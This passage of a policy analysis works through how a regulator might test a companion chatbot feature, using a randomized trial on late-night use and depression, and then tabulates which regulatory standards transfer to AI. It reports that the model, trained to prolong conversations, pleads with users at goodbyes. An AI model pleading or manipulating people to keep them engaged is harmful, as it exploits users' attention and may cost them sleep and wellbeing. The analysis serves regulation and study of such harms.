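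The regulator then asks the company for its launch tests. In those tests, the feature made conversations 12% longer, which is good evidence that it changes behaviour, but the company never measured sleep or mood. The regulator therefore requires a second test, in which the company switches the feature off for 200,000 randomly chosen users for eight weeks and leaves it on for another 200,000. Everyone in the test already had the feature, so nobody faces a new risk. Outside researchers choose beforehand which outcomes to measure and send questionnaires to all participants, including those who leave the app. In each group, 40,000 people reply.

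| Outcome | Feature on | Feature off | Difference, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the app after midnight at least three nights a week | 9.0% | 8.0% | 1.0 point (± 0.17) |
| Scores above a cut-off for serious depression | 10.4% | 10.0% | 0.4 points (± 0.42) |

The feature clearly increases late-night use. The result for depression just misses statistical significance, but the data fit an effect of 0.4 percentage points better than no effect. Across 10 million users, an effect of that size would mean 40,000 more people with serious symptoms. For any one user with such symptoms, the chance that the feature caused them would be only about 4% (0.4/10.4). The regulator should check that the two groups replied at similar rates, since the feature might have affected who answered.

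Engineers replay several thousand recorded goodbyes and find that the pleas began when the company trained the model to prolong conversations, so the company knows what to change. Lost sleep is a plausible explanation for the depression, but the test did not establish it, and Article 5 does not require proof of it.

The existing surveys and small trials of companion chatbots add little, so the large test deserves most of the weight.

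Users would lose almost nothing if an ordinary goodbye replaced the plea, so under the decision rule even a modest probability of harm justifies the change. The regulator could order the change for a year, require a replay test of every new version, and then review the evidence. It could not use the two-group test to justify banning the app, because both groups kept the app.

Under Article 5, the company could reasonably argue that a slightly higher risk of depression is not "significant harm", and that the test did not establish a higher risk anyway. The regulator would have a better chance if the law named the behaviour, as California's does for children.

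### Standards that transfer and standards that do not

| Standard | Does it transfer to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Significant risk instead of proven harm, as for leaded petrol | Yes | Diffuse harms from AI are just as hard to prove in one person |
| Experiments on a single feature, as for gambling machines | Yes, and they work better | A company can change one feature for hundreds of thousands of randomly chosen users |
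| Testing before sale, as for chemicals | With changes | Companies must test again when the model changes, and slow effects appear only after release |
| More harm at higher doses, as for lead | With changes | Minutes of use are a poor measure of dose, so researchers should count specific behaviours |
| Comparison with unexposed people | With changes | Few remain and they are unusual; staged releases can create new comparison groups |
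| Limits on design, as for gambling stakes | With changes | The rule must describe a behaviour, because a new model can produce the same effect in different words |
| Risk assessments by the company, as for social media | With changes | They must include data on users as well as tests of the model |
| Long cohort studies as a condition for acting | No | The product changes before the results arrive |
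| Proof of a mechanism, as for pesticides | No | A model's inner workings do not reveal its effect on people, and the requirement would reward opacity |
| Minimum deaths or losses in a single incident, as in California's SB 53 | Not for diffuse harms | The harm is spread over many people and never appears as one incident |
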